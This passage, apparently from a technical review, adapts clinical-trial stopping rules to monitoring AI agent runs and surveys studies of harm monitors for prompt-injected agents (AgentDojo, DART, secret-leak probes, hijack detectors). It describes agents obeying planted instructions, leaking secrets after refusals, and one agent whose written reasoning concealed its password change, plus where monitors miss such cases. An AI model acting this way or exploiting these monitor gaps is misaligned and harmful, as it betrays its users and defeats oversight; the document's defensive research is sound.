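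Sokolova and Sokolov conclude from the last row that the ranking reverses under continuous monitoring. That result is probably an artefact. The planned boundary's error rate in that row was 4.3%, above the 2.5% limit, whereas a boundary that had become too strict would have produced fewer errors. Standard theory for a boundary of this shape predicts that it would still detect about 86% of effects with continuous looks. The most likely cause is the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when each group has only a few patients.

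Frequent checks alone don't justify using an e-process for an agent, because an operator can replay any fixed schedule on recorded runs, even a check at every step, and set thresholds that use the whole allowance. The operator can do the same with extra checks that an automatic rule triggers, such as one after every error message. An e-process becomes useful when a person may decide to look at any moment, or when runs can last longer than the recorded ones.

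Sokolova and Sokolov also suggest combining the methods, using a boundary for planned checks and an e-process for unplanned ones. If either can halt a run, their error rates may add up. An operator with a 5% error limit could therefore give 4% to the planned checks and 1% to the e-process, which would then halt the run when its value reaches 100.

### The first check and the spacing

The first check should come once the score can distinguish between attempts at the same task, but early enough that halting still saves much of the run. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the probe was near chance for the first two rounds, so the first check should come no earlier than round 3. In the SWE-agent coding runs, waiting from turn 2 to turn 10 raised within-task AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60, and four-fifths of the runs were still going at turn 10. A check at turn 2 would have used most of its error allowance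 on good attempts at hard tasks.

A handful of checks is usually enough. In Ham and colleagues' best designs, going from three checks to five cut the average trial from 38 observations to 30, partly because the first check came sooner. Going from five to seven cut fewer than two more. For an agent, wider spacing means a longer delay before a failure can be caught. If a 40-step run has a check every five steps, a failure that becomes detectable at a random step goes unchecked for two steps on average, or 5% of the run. With a check every ten steps, the average delay is 4.5 steps, or 11%. Closer spacing is worthwhile only if the score changes that quickly, since checking an unchanged score catches nothing new.

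Using fewer checks also makes the search more trustworthy. Three checks with four possible error allowances each give 64 policies, and the best of 64 is less likely to have come out on top by luck than the best of several thousand. If the operator later wants to add a check, they have to set the thresholds again by replaying the recorded runs on the new schedule, because the old thresholds left no allowance for it.

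## Stopping for futility

The c/V rule for deciding whether a run is worth finishing requires the run's chance of success if the monitor doesn't intervene. Statisticians calculate a similar number for half-finished clinical trials, and it depends heavily on what they assume about the rest of the trial.

### Halfway through a trial

Suppose a trial gives a new drug to 40 patients and succeeds if at least 24 of them respond. The existing treatment works for 45% of patients, and 24 is the lowest threshold that gives a new drug that works equally often less than a 5% chance of passing. Nine of the first 20 patients have responded, so the trial needs at least 15 responses from the other 20.

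Conditional power is the chance of final success given the results so far and an assumed response rate p for the remaining patients:

Pr(Binomial(20, p) ≥ 15).

Conditional power is 12.6% if the true rate is the 60% that the investigators hoped for, and 0.6% if it is the 45% observed so far. Both calculations use the same data, so the twentyfold difference comes from the assumed true rate.

Predictive probability averages over all possible response rates, weighting each by how plausible the data make it. *Applications of the prediction of satisfaction design* gives the formula, which comes from a trial design that Lee and Liu published in 2008. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the trial. After nine responses and 11 non-responses, it becomes a Beta(10, 12) distribution, and the number of future responses Y has the probabilities

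Pr(Y = y) = C(20, y) × B(10 + y, 32 − y) / B(10, 12),

where C(20, y) is the number of ways to choose y patients from 20 and B is the beta function. Adding these up from 15 to 20 gives 3.8%. The prior is an assumption too, and one centred on the hoped-for rate gives a higher answer.

| Assumption about the remaining 20 patients | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| They respond at the hoped-for rate of 60% | 12.6% |
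| They respond at the observed rate of 45% | 0.6% |
| Rate unknown, uniform prior | 3.8% |
| Rate unknown, Beta(12, 8) prior centred on 60% | 6.9% |

A board that stopped trials with less than a 5% chance of success would stop this one under two of the four assumptions.

### Which assumption is safest

For large trials, Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give a general formula. If z is the z-score after a fraction t of the data, and θ is the average final z-score that the assumed effect would produce, then

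conditional power = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)).

The data so far contribute z√t to the trial's final z-score, the remaining patients should add θ(1 − t) on average, and the threshold for success is 1.96.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend calculating conditional power under the effect that the investigators originally hypothesised, even though poor interim results make it look optimistic. The observed effect varies a lot by chance, so each extra look gives the trial another opportunity to stop because of a misleadingly poor result. In their example, a trial with 90% power would miss a real effect 10% of the time without early stopping. With six looks, stopping whenever conditional power under the observed effect falls below 20% raises the miss rate to 30.6%.

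If the hypothesised effect is real, the same threshold can't raise the miss rate above 12.5%, even with continuous checking. At least 80% of the stopped trials would have failed anyway, and only 10% of all trials would fail without stopping, so the rule can stop at most 10%/0.8, or 12.5%, of all trials.

The LUME-Lung 2 trial of a lung cancer drug shows how much the choice of assumed effect can matter. Its monitoring board recommended stopping enrolment in 2011 because conditional power under the observed effect was 10%, below the protocol's threshold of 20%. Under the hypothesised effect, it was 62%. When the investigators analysed the data in 2012, they found a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Another problem was that the interim analysis relied on the investigators' own assessments of disease progression, while the final one used a central review.

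Reverse conditional power doesn't require assuming a treatment effect. It is the chance that a trial that only just succeeds would have had interim results this bad or worse. Among 40-patient trials that end with exactly 24 responders, 5.3% have nine or fewer after the first 20 patients, whatever the drug's true response rate. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping at 2.5% or less, so a trial with nine responders at that point would continue. Setting a monitor's threshold from the scores of recorded successful runs follows the same logic, since it also depends on how bad a run can look and still succeed.

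### Beta spending

Stopping an effective treatment for futility is a type II error. Beta spending decides in advance how much of the allowed type II error each look may use, much as an alpha spending function does for efficacy boundaries. It is therefore the closest trial method to dividing a monitor's false-stop allowance among checks. One family of spending functions is

β(t) = β × (1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

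where β is the total allowance and γ controls how early the trial uses it. The table shows Ortega‐Villa and colleagues' boundaries for a 15% allowance and four looks, with the cumulative spending that the formula gives.

| Data collected | Spent, γ = −4 | Stop if z is below | Spent, γ = 2 | Stop if z is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5% | −1.06 | 6.8% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.00 | 11.0% | 1.04 |
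| 75% | 5.3% | 0.98 | 13.5% | 1.57 |
| 100% | 15.0% | 2.01 | 15.0% | 2.01 |

With γ = 2, a trial stops at the first look even if the treatment is doing slightly better than the control. To make up for these early stops, the trial needs about 34% more patients than with γ = −4. An agent's operator can't compensate this way, because lengthening runs doesn't recover the good ones that an early check halted.

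### Binding and non-binding rules

Suppose the 40-patient trial stops if nine or fewer of the first 20 patients respond. If the drug works for only 45% of patients, this rule stops the trial 59% of the time and lowers the chance of wrongly passing the drug from 4.1% to 3.9%. If the drug works for 60%, the rule stops the trial 13% of the time and lowers the chance of correctly passing it from 56.8% to 55.7%. Both chances fall only slightly because most of the stopped trials would have failed anyway.

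The board must obey a binding rule, so the designers can assume the trial will stop when the rule requires it and set a lower final threshold for success. If the protocol required a stop at 11 or fewer responses, the trial could pass a drug with 23 responses instead of 24, and its false-positive rate would still be only 4.7%. But if the board always ignored the rule and the threshold stayed at 23, the rate would be 7.7%.

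With a non-binding rule, the final bar stays at 24, so the false-positive rate is at most 4.1% whether or not the board follows the rule. Following it still reduces power somewhat. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against lowering the bar, because boards nearly always consider other evidence before stopping. Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023) add in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* that a board can continue past a futility threshold just to the next look, when the evidence may be clearer.

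An automatic agent monitor is binding in the everyday sense that nobody can overrule it. If the operator lets a person overrule its stops, the false-stop limit still holds, because letting a flagged run continue can't stop any more good runs. But fewer bad runs may be stopped too, so savings estimated by replaying recorded runs will be too high unless the replay includes the reviewer's decisions.

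### The aducanumab trials

In 2019, the drug company Biogen halted two trials of aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, because of a futility analysis that relied on wrong assumptions. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, most of whom worked for Biogen, report the results in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (2022). The trials had identical designs, with 1,638 patients in EMERGE and 1,647 in ENGAGE.

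The protocol set the futility threshold at a conditional power of 20%. It assumed that future patients in both trials would experience the same effect, estimated from the pooled data. At the interim analysis, about half the patients had been in the trials long enough to complete the 78 weeks. Compared with patients on placebo, those on the high dose had declined 18% less in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The pooled estimate gave a conditional power of 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. The monitoring committee recommended stopping both trials, and Biogen announced the decision in March.

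The final dataset had 65% more observations than the interim one. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo (p = 0.012), while in ENGAGE they had declined 2% more (p = 0.833). Biogen recalculated conditional power from the interim data using each trial's own effect, and got 59% for EMERGE and still 0% for ENGAGE. Using the originally hypothesised effect, a 25% reduction in decline, would have given EMERGE an even higher figure.

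Budd Haeberlein and colleagues identify two assumptions that failed: that the drug would have a similar effect in both trials, and that the effect would stay constant over time. In 2017, Biogen had raised the target dose for carriers of a gene variant, who made up about two-thirds of the participants. The change affected more patients in EMERGE, which had enrolled more slowly. Patients who finished later could therefore have received more of the drug than those whose results went into the forecast.

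Gallo and Roychoudhury show that pooling two trials makes sense when the drug has the same effect in both. They calculate how often a 20% threshold, applied halfway through, would stop a trial of an effective drug when the trial was designed with 90% power. The rate is 9.2% when the calculation uses the trial's own observed effect. Pooling with an equally successful trial cuts it to 4.6%, but pooling with a trial in which the drug does nothing raises it to 17%. A score for an agent's run has the same weakness if it depends mostly on how other attempts at the task turned out.

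None of this proves that aducanumab works. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* recounts that statistical reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration doubted the EMERGE result, while clinical reviewers there found it persuasive. The agency approved the drug in 2021, but *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* reports that ENVISION, a trial intended to verify the benefit, was terminated. The 2019 halt took away researchers' best chance of getting a clear answer from the original trials.

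### The chance of success given the partial run

An agent monitor can estimate a run's chance of success from recorded runs that reached similar states, without assuming a response rate. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) develop a stopping rule of this kind for language models that write out their reasoning on math problems. The models use no tools, and the monitor can stop them at any token.

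Let qₜ be the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the text so far. Let r be the worth of the fallback as a fraction of the worth of a correct answer. If handing the problem to a person is worth 30% as much as a correct answer from the model, r is 0.3. The rule is to stop when

qₜ < r.

This ignores the cost of computing. If finishing costs a further c and a correct answer is worth V, finishing is worth qₜV − c and stopping is worth rV, so stopping is better when qₜ < r + c/V. When the fallback is worth nothing (r = 0), this reduces to the earlier rule, qₜ < c/V.

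Davidov and colleagues prove that stopping at qₜ < r is at least as good as never stopping, provided that qₜ is exact. Each stop replaces an answer worth qₜ on average with a fallback worth more, and the rule leaves all other answers alone. The average gain over never stopping is

E[(r − q at the stop) × 1{stopped}],

where the last factor is 1 for a stopped answer and 0 otherwise. If r is 0.3 and the monitor stops 100 answers with an average chance of 10%, it gives up about 10 correct answers and gets fallbacks worth 30. If the estimates are too low, however, some stops will lose value.

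An exact qₜ would also limit false stops, however often the monitor checks, by the same argument that capped the miss rate in trials at 12.5%. If 30% of runs would fail and the monitor stops a run only when its chance of success is 6% or less, it can stop at most 30%/0.94, or 32%, of all runs. At most 6% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, so the monitor would stop at most 2.7% of good runs. This limit requires qₜ to be correct given everything that has happened in the run, which is a much stronger condition than being calibrated at each check.

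### When waiting is worth more

The rule compares stopping now with finishing, but the monitor can also wait and decide later. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.30 and a run has a 25% chance of success. By the next check, the agent will have tested its main idea, which has a one-in-four chance of working. The run's chance of success will rise to 85% if the idea works and fall to 5% if it doesn't.

| Choice | Expected worth |
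|---|---|
| Finish whatever happens | 0.25 |
| Stop now | 0.30 |
| Wait, then stop if the idea has failed | 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.4375 |

Davidov and colleagues' rule would stop the agent now, but waiting is better if the resources used to reach the next check are worth less than 0.1375 of a correct answer, which is the option value of waiting.

Their own analysis allows for this. They compare their rule with one that checks only once, at token k, and prove that their rule can fall behind by at most

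E[1{stopped before k} × max(q at k − r, 0)].

They call this the recovery surplus, and in the example it is 0.25 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.1375. The surplus is zero if a run whose chance has fallen below r cannot be back above r at token k. It is also zero when k is the first token, so their rule is always at least as good as deciding from the prompt alone.

The rule is also provably the best possible when the underlying model is optimal, but that result offers little guidance for real agents. An optimal model answers correctly whenever it can, so its chance of success on any problem is fixed at 0 or 1 from the start, and waiting for more evidence has no option value.

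For an imperfect agent, the best rule sets the worth of a run at check t to

Wₜ = max(r, E[Wₜ₊₁] − cost of reaching the next check),

and stops when r is the larger of the two. At the end of the run, W is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Davidov and colleagues derive a similar condition, without the cost term, but their practical rule replaces the value of continuing with the option to stop later by the value of never stopping. Their appendix argues that the practical rule still satisfies the condition, but the example shows that it can fail to.

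Calculating Wₜ requires forecasting how the score will change, which is harder than predicting the outcome. Searching for a stopping policy on recorded runs, as Ruan and colleagues did with their cascade, is an easier way to account for waiting. If many runs recover after a bad start, policies that switch off the early checks will do better in the search.

### Estimating the value with a small probe

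Davidov and colleagues used a two-layer neural network to estimate qₜ from the model's final-layer internal state at each token. Like Ruan and colleagues, they labelled every partial answer with the final outcome and trained the network by penalising confident wrong predictions. If a share p of the answers that pass through a given state are correct, the average penalty there is lowest when the estimate is p. A network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities would therefore recover them, given enough data.

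They tested the probe with Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. They measured selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among those the monitor allowed to finish. The comparison methods checked only once, at the 20th token on GSM8K and the 100th on OlympiadBench. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Problems and model | Share stopped | Accuracy without stopping | Best method at a fixed token | Probe at every token | Correct answers kept, per 100 problems |
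|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 70% | 87% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 29 of 87 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 70% | 88% | 88.5% | 99.0% | 30 of 88 |
| OlympiadBench, Phi-3 | 90% | 16% | 33% | 64% | 6 of 16 |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen | 90% | 43% | 75% | 91% | 9 of 43 |

The best prompt-only method reached 34% for Phi-3 on OlympiadBench and 69% for Qwen. The probe's 64% for Phi-3 is nearly double what any other method achieved, but at that setting the probe also stopped 60% of the answers that would have been correct. An operator who abandons stopped runs would lose those answers. Ignoring the computing saved, stopping that often is worthwhile only if the fallback is worth at least 11% of a correct answer.

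A milder setting on GSM8K stopped 10% of answers and raised accuracy to 92% for both models. It kept about 95% of correct answers, but because so few answers were wrong, four or five of every ten stops cut off an answer that would have been correct. On average, it stopped answers before the halfway point. It saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a prompt-only method would save by stopping the same share of answers before they began.

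Like pooled AUROC, selective accuracy compares answers to different problems, so these results may partly reflect which problems are hard. Wrong answers also tend to be longer, so their scores have more chances to fall below the threshold.

Davidov and colleagues set their thresholds by choosing what share of answers to stop, so only the ranking of the scores mattered. An operator who sets the threshold at r also needs accurate probabilities, and the estimates at the moment of stopping were somewhat miscalibrated. Stopping at the first low estimate also tends to select moments when the estimate is too low by chance. A similar problem arises when a trial is checked repeatedly and judged by its observed effect. The operator should therefore use recorded runs to check how often those that crossed the threshold went on to succeed.

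### Where the trial analogy breaks down

A trial estimates one effect, assumed to be fixed, from many patients. Earlier patients' responses don't affect later ones, so early results matter only as evidence about the drug and as part of the total. An agent's run is a single process in which each step changes the situation for the next.

Poor early results therefore affect a trial and an agent's run differently. The 11 patients who didn't respond stay in the trial's total, and only an unusually good second half can make up for them. A coding agent whose first nine fixes fail can still succeed with the tenth, because only the final state of the code counts. It can also ruin a promising run with one bad command. A run's chance of success can jump in a single step, and waiting is most valuable when such a jump is likely soon.

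A probe trained on recorded runs estimates how the recorded agent would have finished from a given state, so using it to forecast the rest of a new run assumes that the current agent behaves like the recorded one. If the operator has since changed the model, the tools or the step limit, the estimate may be as misleading as a forecast based on aducanumab patients on the old dose.

Unlike trial boards, operators can record many runs to the end and count how many recover. They can then use those recordings to test a rule that waits for confirmation before stopping. In the earlier ten-run example, stopping at the first score of 0.75 or more caught three bad runs and halted three good ones. Requiring two such scores in a row would spare all three good runs but catch only one of the bad ones.

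## Detecting a run that turns harmful

A coding agent may work properly for 50 steps, read a web page containing malicious instructions, and start sending out passwords at step 51. The early steps matter for a futility stop, which depends on how the whole run will end. For a harm stop, they may be no evidence of what the agent is doing now, and a test that counts them will react late.

In the earlier worked example, each flag multiplied the likelihood ratio by 2 and each clear check multiplied it by 0.75, so four straight flags at the start of a run raised the ratio to the halting point of 16. Suppose instead that the run starts with ten clear checks, and that the test has no lower boundary, so the monitor keeps checking however good the run looks. The ratio falls to 0.75¹⁰, or 0.056. Eight straight flags then raise it only to 14.4, so the monitor needs nine to halt the run. After fifty clear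 checks, it needs 25. With the lower boundary of Wald's test, the monitor would already have stopped checking.

### Discarding old evidence

The ratio is slow because it compares a run that was bad from the first check with one that is good throughout, and a run that changes at step 51 is neither. A better test considers every possible turning point. If ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio for check i alone, the evidence that the run changed at check k is ℓₖ + … + ℓₜ. The monitor uses whichever k makes this sum largest, or zero if every sum is negative. It doesn't have to store all the sums, because the largest one either extends the previous largest or starts afresh:

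Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ).

This method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. The monitor halts the run when S reaches a threshold h. In the example, each flag adds 0.69 to S and each clear check subtracts 0.29, but S never falls below zero. Starting from zero, ten clear checks therefore leave S at zero, and the next four flags raise it to 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16.

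| Checks so far | Ratio for the whole run | CUSUM, converted to a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clear | 0.056 | 1 |
| 10 clear, 4 flags | 0.90 | 16, halt |
| 10 clear, 9 flags | 28.8, halt | – |

The last check at which S was zero also estimates when the change happened. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to find where an attacker's text begins in a prompt, by running CUSUM on the model's uncertainty about each token. The same estimate could point a reviewer to the file or web page that an agent read just before the change.

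An operator who doesn't know the likelihood ratios can use a simpler increment. *SafeDream* (2026), which describes a monitor for multi-turn attacks, takes the log-odds of a risk score and subtracts their average in harmless conversations. The total stays near zero while scores are ordinary and climbs while they are high. It also climbs on a harmless run if the task keeps the score high, so resetting at zero doesn't solve the problem of repeated signals.

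CUSUM assumes that a run stays bad once it has turned. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that an agent may obey a planted instruction for two steps and then recover. DriftNet labels every step separately and identified the injection points exactly in 98.7% of attacked runs. However, it analyzes a run's log rather than monitoring the run live.

### False alarms against delay

Each reset starts a new test, so on an endless good run CUSUM would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't apply to it. Statisticians instead measure γ, the average number of checks before a false alarm on a good run. If the likelihood ratios are correct, setting h to ln γ keeps the average at γ or more. Once the run has changed, S climbs by an average of D per check, so

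delay ≈ ln γ / D.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the score distributions of bad and good runs, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) sets out the theory behind this formula, including Gary Lorden's 1971 result that no method can achieve a shorter delay when false alarms are very rare.

In the example, D is about 0.105 nats, the average change per check calculated earlier for failing runs. With an average of 1,000 checks between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of 6.9/0.105, or roughly 66 checks. The formula overstates the delay when γ is this small. If the operator tunes the threshold so that false alarms actually average one per 1,000 checks, a closer calculation gives a delay of about 34 checks, which is still more than many runs contain.

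Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 22 checks to the delay. Improving the score shortens the delay much more than allowing more false alarms does. If each check flagged 80% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, D would be 1.9 nats, and the formula would give a delay of under four checks.

If false alarms occur once every 1,000 checks on average, a good run of 50 checks has about a 5% chance of a false stop. The operator can also skip these formulas and set h from the highest S in each recorded good run.

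### A test on hallucinations

Itkin tested these ideas on language models by trying to detect the first made-up token in an answer. The test data contained 2,700 generated answers, and human annotators marked hallucinations in 943 of them. The detectors used 33 numbers per token, including the model's token probabilities and measures of whether the source text supported the claim, but no internal states. About 0.4% of non-hallucinated tokens were followed by a hallucinated one, and hallucinations lasted 11 tokens on average.

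The table compares four detectors, each set to raise one false alarm per 100 sound tokens.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

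The recurrent network with CUSUM was the fastest but caught the fewest hallucinations, and its delay excludes the 76% it missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even the 11.5-token delay is about as long as the average hallucination, so the false claim would often be complete before the alarm.

These results allowed for many false alarms. Answers were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens would interrupt more than half of all sound answers if the alarms came at random.

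Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from scoring each token better rather than from accumulating evidence across tokens. Switching to decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5. Itkin estimated that the 33 numbers contained 3.5 nats of evidence per token, enough in theory to detect a hallucination in 1.3 tokens, but the recurrent network's score captured only 0.78 nats. Recalibrating the score could not recover the rest, because multiplying every increment by a constant has no effect once the threshold is scaled to match. The 1.3-token figure is optimistic because it treats neighbouring tokens as independent. An operator with a slow monitor should still try to improve the probe before changing how its scores are accumulated.

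### When ordinary work moves the score

An agent's internal states also change during ordinary work, and those changes can hide an attack. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a monitor that measures how far each new message or tool result moves the internal state in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. DART adds up these shifts and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

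The first version did badly on ASEval, a benchmark that inserts one or two harmful instructions into an otherwise ordinary run. The total peaked before the attack in 45% of harmful runs with Qwen3-8B and in all of them with Qwen3-32B. All four alarms on harmful runs with Qwen3-32B also came before the attack, so they were false alarms, even though they would be scored as successes if we only counted how many harmful runs were halted.

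The remedy was to adjust the direction so that ordinary shifts averaged zero, and to remove the main ways they varied, such as differences between tools' outputs. Across six models, this raised the share of ASEval attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, with no false alarms. On MT-AgentRisk, where every user message advances the attack, DART caught every harmful run. Its false-alarm rate there averaged 12% and reached 28% for one model, although the threshold was meant to allow 10%.

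DART's total is less of an accumulation than it seems. Each shift is the new state minus the old one, so all the states in between cancel:

total = (current state − starting state) · u,

where u is the chosen direction. With a fixed starting prompt, this is a linear probe on the current state with a constant subtracted. It does not build up weak evidence from many checks as CUSUM does, so its success is better evidence for choosing the direction carefully than for adding up scores.

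### The last moment to stop

A monitor that needs four flags can't prevent damage that the agent does at the first step after the change. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much time a monitor has. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, office and travel tasks while reading tool results that contain planted instructions. Among the runs in which Qwen3-8B obeyed these instructions without written reasoning, it acted in the same step in which it read them in 29% of banking runs and 66% of messaging runs.

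To find out when the agent's course was settled, they replayed each run up to the step where the agent read the planted instruction, then let it continue from there several times. If every continuation ends the same way, the outcome was already fixed. If p(s) is the chance of obeying from situation s and ȳ is the overall rate, the share of the variation that was fixed at that point is

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ)).

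For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. On the banking tasks, 66% of the variation was already fixed when the reasoning agent read the instruction, 78% after it had written 30% of its reasoning, and 87% after 70%. These shares differ between models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, V was only 0.52, so no monitor reading the situation at that point could have predicted its behaviour well.

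Reading the agent's reasoning helps only if the monitor can interpret it. After 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, GPT-4o could not tell which attempts from the same situation would obey the attacker (AUROC 0.50), while the best possible monitor would have reached at least 0.78. Stronger models came much closer to that level. But in one run, the agent concluded in its reasoning that the user's message was unclear and never mentioned a password, then changed the account password as the attacker wanted. All six monitors that read the reasoning scored this run near zero. Probes on internal states did not detect the outcome earlier than a word-based classifier.

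A monitor can instead wait for the agent to write its tool call. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 separated planted actions from requested ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 when they judged the actual calls. Jia and colleagues object that judging the call leaves no time to intervene, but this is a serious problem only if the harness executes the call without waiting for the score. The last useful check on an action such as a bank transfer therefore comes between the agent writing the call and the harness executing it. An earlier warning isn't needed to block the transfer, but it saves computation and can prevent other agents from acting on a bad message.

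### Warnings just before a disclosure

Some harmful outputs, such as a message streamed to a shared channel, take effect as soon as the agent writes them. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether a probe could detect such an output before the model wrote anything. A target agent held a secret, such as a password for deploying software, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for it over as many as 20 rounds. The target often refused several times and then gave in.

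The main probe read the internal state at the last token of the prompt before each of the target's replies or tool calls. Raghav compared each leaking call only with other calls from the same scenario and round, so that the probe could not score well just by recognising a risky scenario or an early round. For comparison, Jev, a commercial language model, read the same conversation and estimated the chance of a leak without training on these data. A simple classifier trained on word counts read only the latest message.

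| Monitor, on new Qwen3-32B runs | AUROC | Leaks caught | Calls flagged in runs that never leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.98 | 31 of 38 (82%) | 5.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.96 | – | – |
| Jev, untrained | 0.75 | 10 of 38 (26%) | 4.8% |

The word-count classifier did nearly as well as the probe without reading any internal states, so the probe's advantage over Jev comes mostly from training. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe that also read the model's private reasoning had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 14 of 26 leaks.

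In the Qwen3-32B development runs, the probe's warning came very late. Its AUROC was 0.96 for whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53 for whether the run would ever leak. Adding up scores from earlier checks, as CUSUM does, would therefore help little here. CUSUM suits harm that leaves evidence over several steps. Detecting a sudden disclosure requires a probe that is accurate at a single check.

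Halting on every alarm would have stopped 59% of the runs in which the target never leaked. These runs had a median of 23 scored calls. A threshold strict enough to halt only about one in twenty of them caught 10 of 38 leaking runs, and Raghav chose that threshold using the test runs themselves, which favours the probe. When he set a threshold for the same target using the probe's training runs, it halted 29% of new runs that never leaked.

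The probe also responded to disclosures that the operator had allowed. When the target had just read the secret from its file, the probe raised an alarm for nearly every disclosure, permitted or forbidden. At other times, it raised one for 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. An operator who wanted to block only forbidden disclosures would need another check. The secrets were also fixed strings, so a filter searching the output for them would have caught every leak. The experiment did not test reworded or encoded secrets, for which a probe would be more useful.

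### A high AUROC and no detections

In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases, the clearest evidence against choosing a harm monitor by AUROC. The monitors had to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read. Gao fixed the probes and thresholds beforehand, then tested them once on 119 cases with ten attempts at each. In 82 cases, at least one attempt reached the point where the monitor could score it. Of these, 75 had at least one harmless attempt, 38 had at least one harmful attempt, and 31 had both.

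| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful cases caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Harmful cases caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.786 | 2 of 38 | 2.7% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 0% | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Text and last-token state | 0.799 | 1 of 38 | 0% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Internal state averaged over the prompt | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 | 0% |

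The monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.922, caught the fewest cases at both settings. Its AUROC is calculated over individual attempts and the other three over whole cases, so it isn't directly comparable with them. But the detection columns use the same unit for all four monitors.

The false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% at the 10% setting are a separate failure. The text monitor's rates were as high as the probe's, so the likely cause is the mismatch between calibration and test cases rather than the use of internal states.

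Scoring each case on ten attempts makes the test harder than scoring it on one. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts scores above the threshold, which makes sense for an operator who retries each task many times but not for one who runs it once. Gao later repeated the analysis using only the first attempt at each case, with new thresholds. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases and the combined monitor caught 2. At the 10% setting, each caught 9. There are too few cases to settle much, and at the 10% setting the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

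The main result also rests on only 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Catching none of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The experiment covered one kind of attack, one model and one layer, and it never halted an agent, so it could not show whether an alarm would have prevented harm.

Gao's monitors did much better on single requests. At the 5% setting, using text along with internal states raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 50% to 64%, but did not improve predictions of refusals. Both combined monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits. Gao required 80% detection and so counted them as failures, but many operators would accept less.

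Changing how the probe was trained also helped in one test. Gao trained the refusal probe to rank well only where false alarms were below 10%, and at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. However, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, and detection at the 5% setting fell from 72% to 57%.

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports a far better result for hijacked agents. Its probe on Qwen3-8B caught 97% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.996. The choice of model alone cannot explain a gap this large. Gao's thresholds were set on separate cases and had to hold over ten attempts, whereas a detection rate read from a test set's own ROC curve doesn't have to meet either condition. Results also depend on which harmless cases a test includes, as Mohsin and Rahman found when they added agents that refused to collude.

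### When attacks are rare

Even a monitor that keeps to its false-alarm limit will raise mostly false alarms if few runs are attacked. If a share π of runs turn harmful, and the monitor catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the chance that an alarm is correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that reads an agent's tool calls. Its AUROC was 0.879, but when 2% of runs contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct. That percentage ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the share of harmless runs that resembled attacks.

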